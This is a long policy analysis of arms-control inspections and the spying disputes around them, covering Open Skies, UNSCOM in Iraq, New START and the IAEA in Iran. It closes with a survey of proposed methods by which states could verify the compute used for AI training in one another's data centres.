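Countries without satellites lost the most when Open Skies was abandoned. Members made 22 flights over Russia during the first phase of the war in Ukraine, according to the Finnish study *Turbulence in arms control*, published by FIIA. Ukraine also invited flights over its own territory in 2014 so that others could see what was happening near the Russian border. Any member could buy the pictures, which were hard to dismiss as forgeries because both sides had supervised how they were produced. Officers from Russia and NATO countries also met regularly aboard the planes.

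In its *DOD Statement on Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal*, the U.S. Department of Defense said it would explore giving allies more American images to fill the gap. But allies relying on those images would see only what Washington chose to share. Commercial satellites were a better substitute, and in the winter of 2021–22 companies published pictures of Russian forces massing around Ukraine. Russia began its full-scale invasion less than ten weeks after leaving the treaty.

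The remaining 32 members promised to keep the treaty going, but by the end of 2021 they had not agreed on flights for the following year. Some had applied to fly over Russia in 2022, but Russia declined. Only eight members had certified aircraft with sensors. Bulgaria had stopped flying its own, and Sweden had decided to stop leasing its plane to others. Germany had a new plane awaiting certification, which it used outside the treaty in July 2021 to photograph floods at home.

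At the members' fifth review conference, in Vienna in October 2025, the Belarusian diplomat Vasily Pavlov said that the two withdrawals had reduced the treaty's area by 80 per cent, according to BelTA's *MFA* (2025). He said that some other members might be considering leaving, but that Belarus would stay. Belarus had no planes of its own and had always relied on Russian ones. When it asked Germany and Romania about leasing a plane, they said that talks were impossible in the current political and military situation. Neither Russia nor the United States had rejoined by December 2026.

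## Inspectors suspected of spying: Iraq, Russia and Iran, 1991 to 2026

When Pompeo took the United States out of the Open Skies Treaty, he said Russia appeared to be using photographs from its flights to choose targets. Iraq, Russia and Iran have similarly complained that inspectors on their soil gathered information for an enemy. In Iraq's case, the American government admitted that this was partly true.

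### How the inspectors in Iraq came to depend on spies

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and the council created a UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, for the rest. UNSCOM relied on governments to lend it weapons experts, often for only a few weeks at a time. Most came from Western countries, though Russia sent some.

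Iraq declared some of its weapons and hid others, so the inspectors had to know where to look. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) reported that the inspectors' success had always depended on intelligence, such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph, and that they were running out of leads. Only national intelligence agencies could supply more, and they wanted to see what the inspectors found.

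By the mid-1990s, Iraqi security units were moving documents and equipment to hide them from inspectors. In February 1996, an UNSCOM team began listening to Iraqi communications to find out how the units did it, according to a press report on Global Policy Forum's website. Time reported that Scott Ritter, an American inspector, had persuaded Israeli intelligence to provide radio scanners, which inspectors carried around Iraq in backpacks. British specialists deciphered the recordings. By the end of 1997, Richard Butler, who headed UNSCOM, worried that an Iraqi search would expose the inspectors who wore the equipment. The United States took control of the operation in 1998, according to Vest and Madsen (1999), who note that newspapers disagreed about which agencies took part and what methods they used.

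### Whom the eavesdropping served

The story came out in January 1999. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that American officials acknowledged having received intelligence from UNSCOM but called it a by-product of the search for weapons. The officials denied using the inspectors to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. A Washington Post article the next day, reproduced in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, reported that coded radio traffic had been monitored for nearly three years.

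It would have been hard to separate the search for Iraq's weapons from spying on Saddam, because the security units that hid the weapons also protected him. A recording that showed where a lorry full of documents was going might also show how his bodyguards moved. An American analyst could use it for either purpose without asking an inspector to do anything improper.

In March the Post reported a second operation, which had much less to do with disarmament. UNSCOM sent pictures from its cameras at Iraqi factories to its Baghdad office by radio. American technicians had hidden antennas in this equipment to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, according to Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The Post's sources said UNSCOM neither knew about the operation nor benefited from it. A White House spokesman would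 not discuss whether UNSCOM had known, but insisted that everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM break through Iraq's concealment (CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*).

Iraq could also point to how its enemies might have used the information. In December 1998, after Butler reported that Iraq was not cooperating, the inspectors left and the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. Of the 100 targets listed in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (Arkin, 1999), only 13 had to do with chemical or biological weapons or missiles, while 49 belonged to the regime, including palaces and the secret police. Arkin linked this choice of targets to the intelligence the Americans had gained through UNSCOM. The list does not prove which intelligence led to which target, but the UNSCOM recordings concerned the same security services.

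The accusation of spying was true, at least of the American government, but it does not explain most of Iraq's obstruction. Iraqi soldiers fired over inspectors' heads in June 1991 to keep them away from uranium enrichment equipment, almost five years before the eavesdropping began. UNSCOM had wanted to eavesdrop mainly because of Iraq's concealment.

The scandal helped to end UNSCOM. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, would accept tips from governments but did not want to trade information for them. These changes removed the worst of the conflict of interest, though an inspector employed by the UN could still secretly work for someone else. Iraq refused to admit the new team until November 2002, by which time the United States was threatening to invade.

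### Hiding weapons and hiding their absence

After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, searched Iraq for banned weapons and found no significant stocks. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its undeclared chemical and biological weapons in 1991 and kept few records that could prove it. According to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Report* (2004), the group's findings confirmed Blix's February 2003 assessment that there was no evidence of remaining weapons.

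Saddam's reasons for resisting inspectors for so long go back to the 1980s and early 1990s, according to the Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent*. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian ground attacks during the war of 1980 to 1988, and that missile attacks on Tehran had broken Iran's will. He also thought such weapons had kept the American-led coalition from going further in 1991. He wanted sanctions lifted, but he did not want Iran to know that he no longer had the weapons.

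Those two aims conflicted. The Security Council would lift sanctions only if it was satisfied that Iraq had disarmed, and Tehran would have learned of its finding too. A government that pretends to have weapons is afraid that inspectors will find nothing and say so. Managed access can protect a missile design, because inspectors don't need to see it to do their job, but it can't hide their conclusion, which would expose the bluff. Khrushchev had the same problem with his missile bluff, and the political scientists Coe and Vaynman have since used Iraq in a general theory of why arms control is rare.

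Saddam gave another reason, closer to the complaints about spying. In June 2004 he told George Piro, the FBI agent questioning him, that he had been more afraid of Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than of American retaliation for keeping inspectors out. He thought UN inspectors would have shown the Iranians where they could do the most damage to Iraq. An inspection report could therefore have hurt him in two ways, by revealing that he had no special weapons and by describing the bases and factories he would have to defend without them.

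This evidence has limits. Saddam was a prisoner explaining a disastrous decision, and emptywheel (2009), an American political blog, accused the Survey Group of leading its witness. The group found no written plan to revive the weapons programmes and relied heavily on what Saddam's subordinates believed he wanted. When an American invasion looked likely, Saddam let the inspectors in despite his fear of Iran and declared that he had no banned weapons. The Iraq Survey Group also reports that he told his generals the same thing in December 2002, which surprised many of them. Until he let the inspectors in, he had probably refused because he wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he had banned weapons, protect himself from American spies and preserve what he could for later.

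American officials took Saddam Hussein's resistance to inspections as a sign of hidden weapons. They had good reason to in 1991, when Iraq did have them, but by 2002 his resistance was no longer a sign of that.

### Russia closes its bases

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. At a missile base, inspectors picked one missile and counted the warheads on it, which were covered to hide their design.

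Unlike challenge inspections, the New START system worked in practice. The United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections by February 2023, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), all of them before the two governments agreed to pause visits in March 2020 because of Covid-19. Eighteen visits each a year for nine years would make 324, so the two sides had used almost every visit the treaty allowed. They had also exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons.

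In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States decided not to renew the pause. On 8 August it gave notice of an inspection. Within a day, Russia exempted all its facilities from inspection. It said that Western visa and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States, and that this gave the Americans an unfair advantage. The United States replied that Russian inspectors could get visas and travel on commercial flights. It also argued that the treaty's exemption clause covered temporary problems at particular sites, not a whole country.

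Officials could have solved the travel problem in the commission the treaty had set up for such disputes. But Russia called off the commission's November meeting four days before it was due to start, citing the "extremely negative situation" in relations with Washington, and would not set a new date.

The argument about targets came later. In December 2022 Ukrainian drones struck two bases that housed Russian long-range bombers. On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START. In *Presidential Address to Federal Assembly*, Putin (2023) claimed that NATO specialists had helped to equip the drones. According to Meduza (2023), he said it was nonsense to admit American inspectors while Washington was helping Ukraine to attack Russian aviation. NTI's *Whither New START* spells out the implication that inspectors might collect intelligence for attacks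 on the bases they visited.

### What an inspector could have told Ukraine

Inspectors at a bomber base might have learned which aircraft could fly, where crews stored weapons and how quickly guards reacted to strangers. Some of that could help an attacker, and few governments would want to show it to a country that was arming their enemy. But it would have added little to what the United States already knew, because New START barred each side from hiding its weapons from the other's satellites, and the bombers stood in the open. Any record inspectors made of a plane's location would also be out of date once the plane took off.

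A later attack supports this view. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used drones launched from lorries to hit bombers at several Russian air bases. By then, no American inspector had visited Russia under the treaty for more than five years.

Russia also refused much more than its security argument required. Ukraine had attacked bomber bases, so Russia could have offered to keep admitting inspectors to its missile silos and submarine ports while it closed the airfields. Instead, it closed all its sites to inspectors, stopped the regular exchange of data and refused to meet in the commission. Its foreign ministry gave a broader reason for the suspension, that the United States was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat". No change in inspection procedure would have answered that complaint about American policy. The claim about targets had some merit, but Russia had closed its bases four months before the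 first drone struck, so it seems to have used the claim mostly to justify a decision it had made for other reasons.

The United States called the suspension legally invalid and retaliated. It withheld its twice-yearly data in March 2023, though in May it published its total numbers of weapons to show that it was acting responsibly. In June it stopped sending daily notifications. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) presents withholding the data and notifications as a lawful response to Russian violations.

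Russia promised to stay within New START's limits, and apparently it mostly did. But satellites could not confirm the number of warheads, and in September 2022 Russia had declared 1,549, one below the limit. In January 2025 the State Department was confident that Russia had not made a large breach in the previous year but could not rule out a small one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. The loss of inspections therefore left Washington unsure about a small number of warheads, which matters less for deterrence than for the treaty's reputation.

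In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump told a reporter that the offer "sounds like a good idea to me", but apparently never gave a formal answer (Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump called the same day for experts to work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) noted that no negotiations were under way.

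US-Russia arms control talks had still not begun by the autumn. In September the Kremlin said they should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reported that their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, and *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Reuters, 2026) reported that they set no timetable. Neither the United States nor Russia now has any right to inspect the other's long-range nuclear weapons. Cuts at the American agencies that would help carry out a new treaty have left fewer people to do the work.

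### Iran cuts access, 2021 to 2025

Iran had stronger reasons than Russia to worry about targeting, but it began restricting inspectors well before anyone bombed its nuclear plants. In a 2015 agreement with six powers, it accepted unusually close monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, a 1997 agreement that widened inspectors' access, and stopped giving the IAEA early design information about new plants. Since then, inspectors have had no access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

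Iran imposed the restrictions mainly to put pressure on Washington, but they also left the agency unable to say how many centrifuges Iran had. Inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants and measured the uranium there.

On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations by failing to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared locations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iranian officials and state media accused the agency of giving the attackers a justification and of passing secrets to Israel, including scientists' names. The accusation about justification rests partly on the timing of the board's finding, though the underlying dispute was years old. No public evidence has confirmed that the agency passed secrets to Israel.

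The agency itself stopped inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director-general, replied that the safeguards agreement could not be suspended under any circumstances. But he had also reminded the board of earlier resolutions in which the agency's members called armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of the UN Charter.

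In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. The agreement covered every declared facility and required Iran to report on the bombed ones. By November Iran had done nothing to carry it out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. On 20 November the board asked for regular reports on Iran's enriched uranium, and the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

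### A second war

In early February 2026 Iran told the agency that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under the threat of attack. The agency had seen regular vehicle traffic in commercial satellite images of the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to enter the complex, and Iran refused.

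The agency also wanted information about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had told it about the plant in June 2025, and inspectors had been due to visit it on the day Israel attacked. The agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was. It now offered to examine the design documents at Iran's nuclear headquarters in Tehran, which would have kept its staff away from the site. Iran did not take up the offer.

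Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. The agency halted its work in Iran for a second time. In the following weeks it recorded damage to the entrance buildings of the enrichment plant at Natanz and to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station.

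Inspectors returned to Bushehr from 1 to 3 June. It was the only one of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities that the agency had information about and access to. That month Grossi said that an interim agreement between Washington and Tehran required access for his inspectors, but Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*).

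### Inspection data as targeting information

The agency's information probably could not have helped the attackers much with the large plants. Western governments had known about Natanz since 2002, and their own intelligence services had exposed the underground plant at Fordow in 2009. Inspectors could tell an air force what was in a particular hall, but it did not need them to find the building. In February 2026 Iran said that the new plant at Isfahan, which no inspector had ever visited, had also come under attack. If so, the attackers either found it without the agency's help or hit it along with the sites around it.

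Iran has not said where its enriched uranium is now, and it could have moved it, since gas cylinders are much easier to move than a centrifuge hall. On the eve of the 2025 attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, just short of weapons grade. The agency's yardstick for a first bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 42 kilograms of uranium at that enrichment, so Iran had enough for about ten bombs if it enriched the material further.

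Inspectors would have to visit the uranium to verify it, and anyone who learned where they went would know where to strike. Managed access cannot hide a building's location from the inspectors inside it. The board's resolution of November 2025 increased the risk by asking for reports on the uranium's "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels". Those reports go to 35 governments, including the United States, which had bombed the sites five months before the resolution. Their contents also soon become public. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) both described the agency's November 2026 report on the day it was circulated.

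The agency could report quantities to the board and keep the locations to itself, or inspectors could measure the uranium at a place that Iran chose and would not use again. Neither method would be safe if an attacker could follow the inspectors or track the lorries, and both would require Iran to trust the agency's staff. A promise not to attack would be more useful. India and Pakistan have agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They do not inspect each other's sites, but they have exchanged lists of them every year since 1992 so that each country knows which places to avoid, even though the same information could help an attacker.

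Iran's fear is therefore sound where it concerns the stockpile, but it is a much weaker reason to close everything else. Ten declared facilities besides Bushehr were undamaged in the 2025 attacks, including the Tehran research reactor, whose location has been public for decades. Iran also declined to show inspectors the design papers for the Isfahan plant in an office, which would have been less risky than a visit. Silence about the uranium also gives Tehran something to bargain with and makes the next attack harder to plan. Iran has a good reason to hide the material from American bombers, but the same secrecy would hide an attempt to build a bomb.

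Iran's position had hardly moved by the end of 2026. In November it told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while President Trump was threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities. It complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked that the agency's data not be "disclosed, misused or exploited". The agency suggested gradual technical steps and said it could return at short notice.

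At the board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out of the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr. Iran's state broadcaster reported the country's ambassador, Reza Najafi, as saying that blaming Iran meant "reversing cause and effect" (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). On 7 December the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency had no inspectors in the country, that the new supreme leader had not authorised talks, and that Iran had the expertise to rebuild its damaged installations (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026).

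## What compute verification would check, and what it would expose, 2023 to 2026

Inspectors of AI data centres, like inspectors of Iran's enriched uranium, would learn things that a rival could use. No inspector has yet entered a data centre under an international agreement on AI, so the methods researchers have designed for such inspections are the best guide to what inspectors would learn. The methods that would reveal the least are mostly the furthest from being ready.

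So far, governments have relied on what companies tell them. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European Union's threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that neither the American nor the European rule included an independent technical way to check the reported figures.

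*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the missing check into two tasks. A verifier has to confirm that the declared work was what the operator said it was, and that no undeclared work took place in known or hidden data centres.

### A training run that takes 29 days

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a country has declared a data centre with 100,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A forbidden run there would take:

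10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

Quarterly inspections would leave gaps long enough for three such 29-day runs, and a visit on the same day of every month would usually leave time for one. Surprise visits would do better. If inspectors came on k random days a year and always recognised a forbidden run in progress, the chance of at least one visit falling during the run would be about 1 − (1 − 29/365)ᵏ, or 28 per cent for four visits, 63 per cent for twelve and 95 per cent for thirty-six. A data centre with a million chips would finish the run in three days, so inspectors would practically have to be stationed there, as the Americans were beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk.

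A person looking at a rack of chips cannot tell whether it is training a model or running one. Researchers therefore want instruments to record what the chips do, so that auditors can check the records later. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what each chip did, the verifier tests whether the register is accurate, and the two sides check whether the unexplained chip-hours are enough to hide a violation.

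In the example, the forbidden run needs about 69 million chip-hours and the data centre has 876 million a year, so the verifier would have to account for more than 92 per cent of the year's chip-hours to rule out a single hidden run. If the country had ten such data centres and could spread a run across them, the figure would rise to more than 99 per cent. The audits would also have to be frequent, because a yearly audit might uncover the violation eleven months after the model was finished, when copies of it could be anywhere.

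### Where the chips are

Compute accounting starts with counting chips. Inspectors could visit each declared data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart say this could begin immediately. These inspections require physical access to the halls, where inspectors would see what kinds of chips the operator has, how it connects and cools them, and how much space it has left for more. As one protection, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping AI chips away from sensitive sites where possible. Inspectors would then not have to cross a military base to reach them.

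Inspectors can count chips only in the data centres they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI had located data centres holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it had looked only for large ones. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, which would include the one in the example. Smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if dangerous training needed less computing power, the search for hidden chips would be the first part of verification to fail.

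One paper proposes verifying AI compute mainly by tracking new chips from the factory, which is feasible while so few companies make them. It also compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had the right to request challenge inspections for 29 years, and none has used it. The comparison covers technical feasibility but not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, so it cannot show whether governments would use that right under an AI agreement.

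Servers in known places could also check a chip's location by sending it signals and timing the replies. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Several servers together could establish which country or region it is in. This reveals very little else, and nobody has to enter the building. But a well-equipped cheat could still fake the location, and the method does not show what the chip is doing.

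*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. The US Commerce Department, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out these checks, which could be in place within about a year. The checks are immediately intended to enforce US export controls, but they could also help with an international agreement. Chip tracking has already met political resistance.

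### Power meters and current probes

Every arithmetic operation uses energy, so a meter on the power supply gives some idea of how much work a chip has done. A verifier could also place antennas, microphones or heat cameras beside the racks. Baker and colleagues favour such sensors because operators could add them to existing data centres without replacing any chips. Baker and colleagues propose letting both sides vet the sensors and analysing the readings confidentially.

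That protection matters because the readings can reveal a lot. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites experiments in which observers worked out a model's architecture and some of its training settings from a chip's magnetic field or its memory traffic. But the paper's own measurements show that power readings alone put only weak limits on hidden computation, so a verifier would need more access.

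More detailed electrical measurements have done better in a small test. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the supply cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detection software learned the pattern of current during the chip's declared work, which was idling or answering requests, and flagged anything that looked different. Without any examples of training to learn from, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows in which forbidden training took place. When it monitored a whole day of recordings, it detected all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

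Two other studies from 2026 instead taught their software with examples of forbidden training. Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97 per cent accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 per cent across nine types of chip. But both detection rates fell for some disguised training that was not among those examples, in the worst cases to below half.

Kimpson's method avoids that problem but depends on an honest recording of the declared work, which the verifier must make on the operator's own chips. If the recording is flawed, the monitor can miss hidden training. Running some known training to test the monitor exposes some of these failures but not all.

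The test also used one chip and a model of only 168 million parameters. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if the same rate held across 100,000 chips with separate probes, the verifier would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

### Fingerprints of network traffic

Hidden computation is of little use until the results leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes putting a recording device on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The device computes a hash of the data that passes through. A hash is a short string of digits that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from it.

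The verifier receives only the hashes, while the operator stores the original data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. The operator sends that data to a secure facility, which checks whether it matches the hashes and fits the declared work, without the verifier ever reading it. The hashes might still show how busy the data centre is, but they would not show its customers' prompts or its models' outputs.

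If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k records, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance, however much traffic there is in total. If one in 100,000 is false, the same number of checks gives only about a 3 per cent chance, so the method is good at catching widespread misreporting but poor at catching rare false records.

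The design also addresses an old problem with inspection instruments, which is that each side suspects the other of rigging them. Cankaya and colleagues split the light in the optical fibres so that each side can watch what the other's equipment sends, and the two sides don't have to trust the same processor. This lets the operator confirm that only hashes go out and the verifier confirm that they are correct. The longer proposal *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* uses the same kind of network taps and also avoids relying on chips that both sides trust.

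Nobody has yet built and tested the device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, and think the design could serve data centres with more than 100,000 chips. The largest remaining gap is that AI models do not always give exactly the same output when a computation is repeated, which makes tampering harder to spot. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that largely removes this variation in a production model. The design also assumes the device sits on the only route out of the building, so someone still has to inspect the building. The device can make it hard to get the results of hidden work out, but it does not show that no hidden work took place.

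Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the traffic instead of recording it. An operator might connect chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry the text a model produces, but not the much larger volume of data chips exchange when training a model together. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and network equipment but not the code, much as nuclear inspectors in a centrifuge hall looked at the pipes and not the machines. This could work with minor changes to existing technology, but the operator could no longer use those chips for large training runs, including permitted ones.

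### Re-running the declared work

Network records can show that data left a building, but a verifier may also want to know whether a training run happened as declared. It can check by repeating part of the run. The operator saves the model's parameters at intervals, and the verifier chooses a few stretches between saved versions, re-runs them with the declared code and data, and checks whether each result matches the next saved version. Re-running 1 per cent of the run in the example would take a thousand chips 29 days.

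This check needs the code, the data and the parameters, and anyone who copied all of them would have stolen the model. The proposed protection is to re-run the work in a facility that both sides have examined and that releases only the answer. Harack and colleagues call it a mutually verified data centre and discuss neutral ground as one possible location. As an article in Lawfare explains, one party runs agreed code on its own private data, and the other sees only the result but can be certain that the code and data were the right ones.

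A building that held the best American and Chinese models would be an extraordinary target for spies, so both governments would have to be very confident in its security. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

Two companies have begun small trials. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot system that combines network taps with re-running computations on a rack of H200 chips. Amodo also hosted the chip that Kimpson tested. The start-up Lucid Computing has fitted instruments to racks of older H100 chips and is letting a government-funded team try to defeat them. That team controls the test plan and publishes both its failures and its successes, which should make its findings more reliable than a developer's own. Amodo's paper gives no results from either trial.

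### Reports signed by the chip

The chip that performs a computation can provide the most precise record of it. Some of the features that attestation needs are already common. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and "confidential computing" keeps data hidden while the chip processes it. In principle, the chip's signed report could give only the total number of operations performed and reveal nothing about the model.

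But the verifier has to trust the chip. Washington and Beijing would each doubt reports from the other country's chips. Baker and colleagues think that on-chip features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method, but list untrusted suppliers among several severe security problems. Older chips without secure features might need replacing.

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative and found that the ones most useful for a treaty, such as a secure counter of operations, were the least mature. H100 chips already count their operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and software can access them. One proposal would add 10,000 tiny security circuits to each chip, taking up less than 1 per cent of its area. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that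 it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work had started in April 2026, when the ratings appeared, the counters would become widespread between about late 2031 and 2034. By then, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in a few companies that governments can supervise.

Ansari would require only that chips show when somebody has tampered with them, not that they be tamper-proof. Nuclear inspectors already work to that standard, because a determined host can break one of their seals but cannot easily hide the break. A quicker alternative is a separate secure processor attached to an existing AI chip, inside a casing that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be designed and tested in under two years.

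### What the inspectors would know

If inspectors used most of these methods at the 100,000-chip data centre without effective protections, they would learn much more than whether it had carried out a forbidden run:

| Subject | What they would learn | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The number and type of chips, the power supply and the space for expansion | Counting chips |
| Bottlenecks | How much of the chips' rated speed the operator achieves, and how often they fail | Registers of chip-hours |
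| Schedules | When a large run began, and so roughly when a new model will be ready | Power and network records |
| Methods | The model's size and design, the training code and the data | Physical sensors and re-running |
| Military use | Which chips do secret work, and when they are busiest | Gaps in the register |

An inspector could also combine disclosed facts to infer others. As a rule of thumb, the number of operations in a training run is about six times the number of model parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. An inspector who knew that a run took 10²⁶ operations, and learned from a sensor that the model had a trillion parameters, could calculate that its developer had used about 17 trillion tokens of data.

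Failure rates are another example. Meta reported 419 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have about 48 failures a day. A competitor that saw a much lower number would know that the operator had solved an expensive problem.

Better protection of trade secrets would not solve the problem of military work. The verifier in the example has to account for more than 92 per cent of the chip-hours. If the armed forces used 10 per cent of the data centre and refused to explain what for, the verifier could not rule out a forbidden run, even if all the other work was accounted for. The armed forces could move their work to separate chips outside the agreement, but then the other side would want to know how many of those chips there were. Harack and colleagues assume that future treaties may have to cover even secret uses by armies and intelligence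 agencies, and that verification must work without exposing them.

### How long the technology would take

Harack and colleagues make other pessimistic assumptions, including that algorithms improve rapidly and that training works almost as well across many small data centres as in one large one. On these assumptions, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. This would require both monitoring hardware in data centres and the jointly verified facility. They expect only limited success in verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons even after five years, because the devices move around and armies are reluctant to show them.

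Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: features in the chips, network taps and physical sensors. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They think each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed, and each could compensate for weaknesses in the others. But until much more research is done, a capable state could probably get around the technical layers.

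The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but how well they would work is uncertain, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. They also protect secrets less well. An engineer answering questions about a training run could reveal much more than a hash does, and the UN inspections in Iraq showed the risk of inspectors depending on intelligence agencies.

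Scher and Thiergart found that most of the methods they studied needed years of research, but that greater access could often substitute for missing technology. Governments would therefore have to let people into their data centres if they wanted an agreement soon, or fund the research and wait if they wanted to reveal as little as possible. The tests of 2026 have not changed this. They produced one promising result on a single chip and one discouraging result about power readings. A network device exists only as a design, and the pilot systems are still small.

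### The joint US-Chinese paper

On 24 November 2026, five days after the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by a group of Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on past cooperation between countries to explore what the United States and China could verify together. It proposes turning broad goals for AI into specific, checkable claims. Amodo gives examples: that certain chips only run models and do not train them, or that the model in use is the one that passed a safety test.

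Shih and colleagues describe what they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as three complementary ways to check claims. They do not present any of these mechanisms, which vary in maturity, as ready for a treaty. They want more research and testing, as well as discussions with public authorities and industry, before anyone settles on an arrangement.

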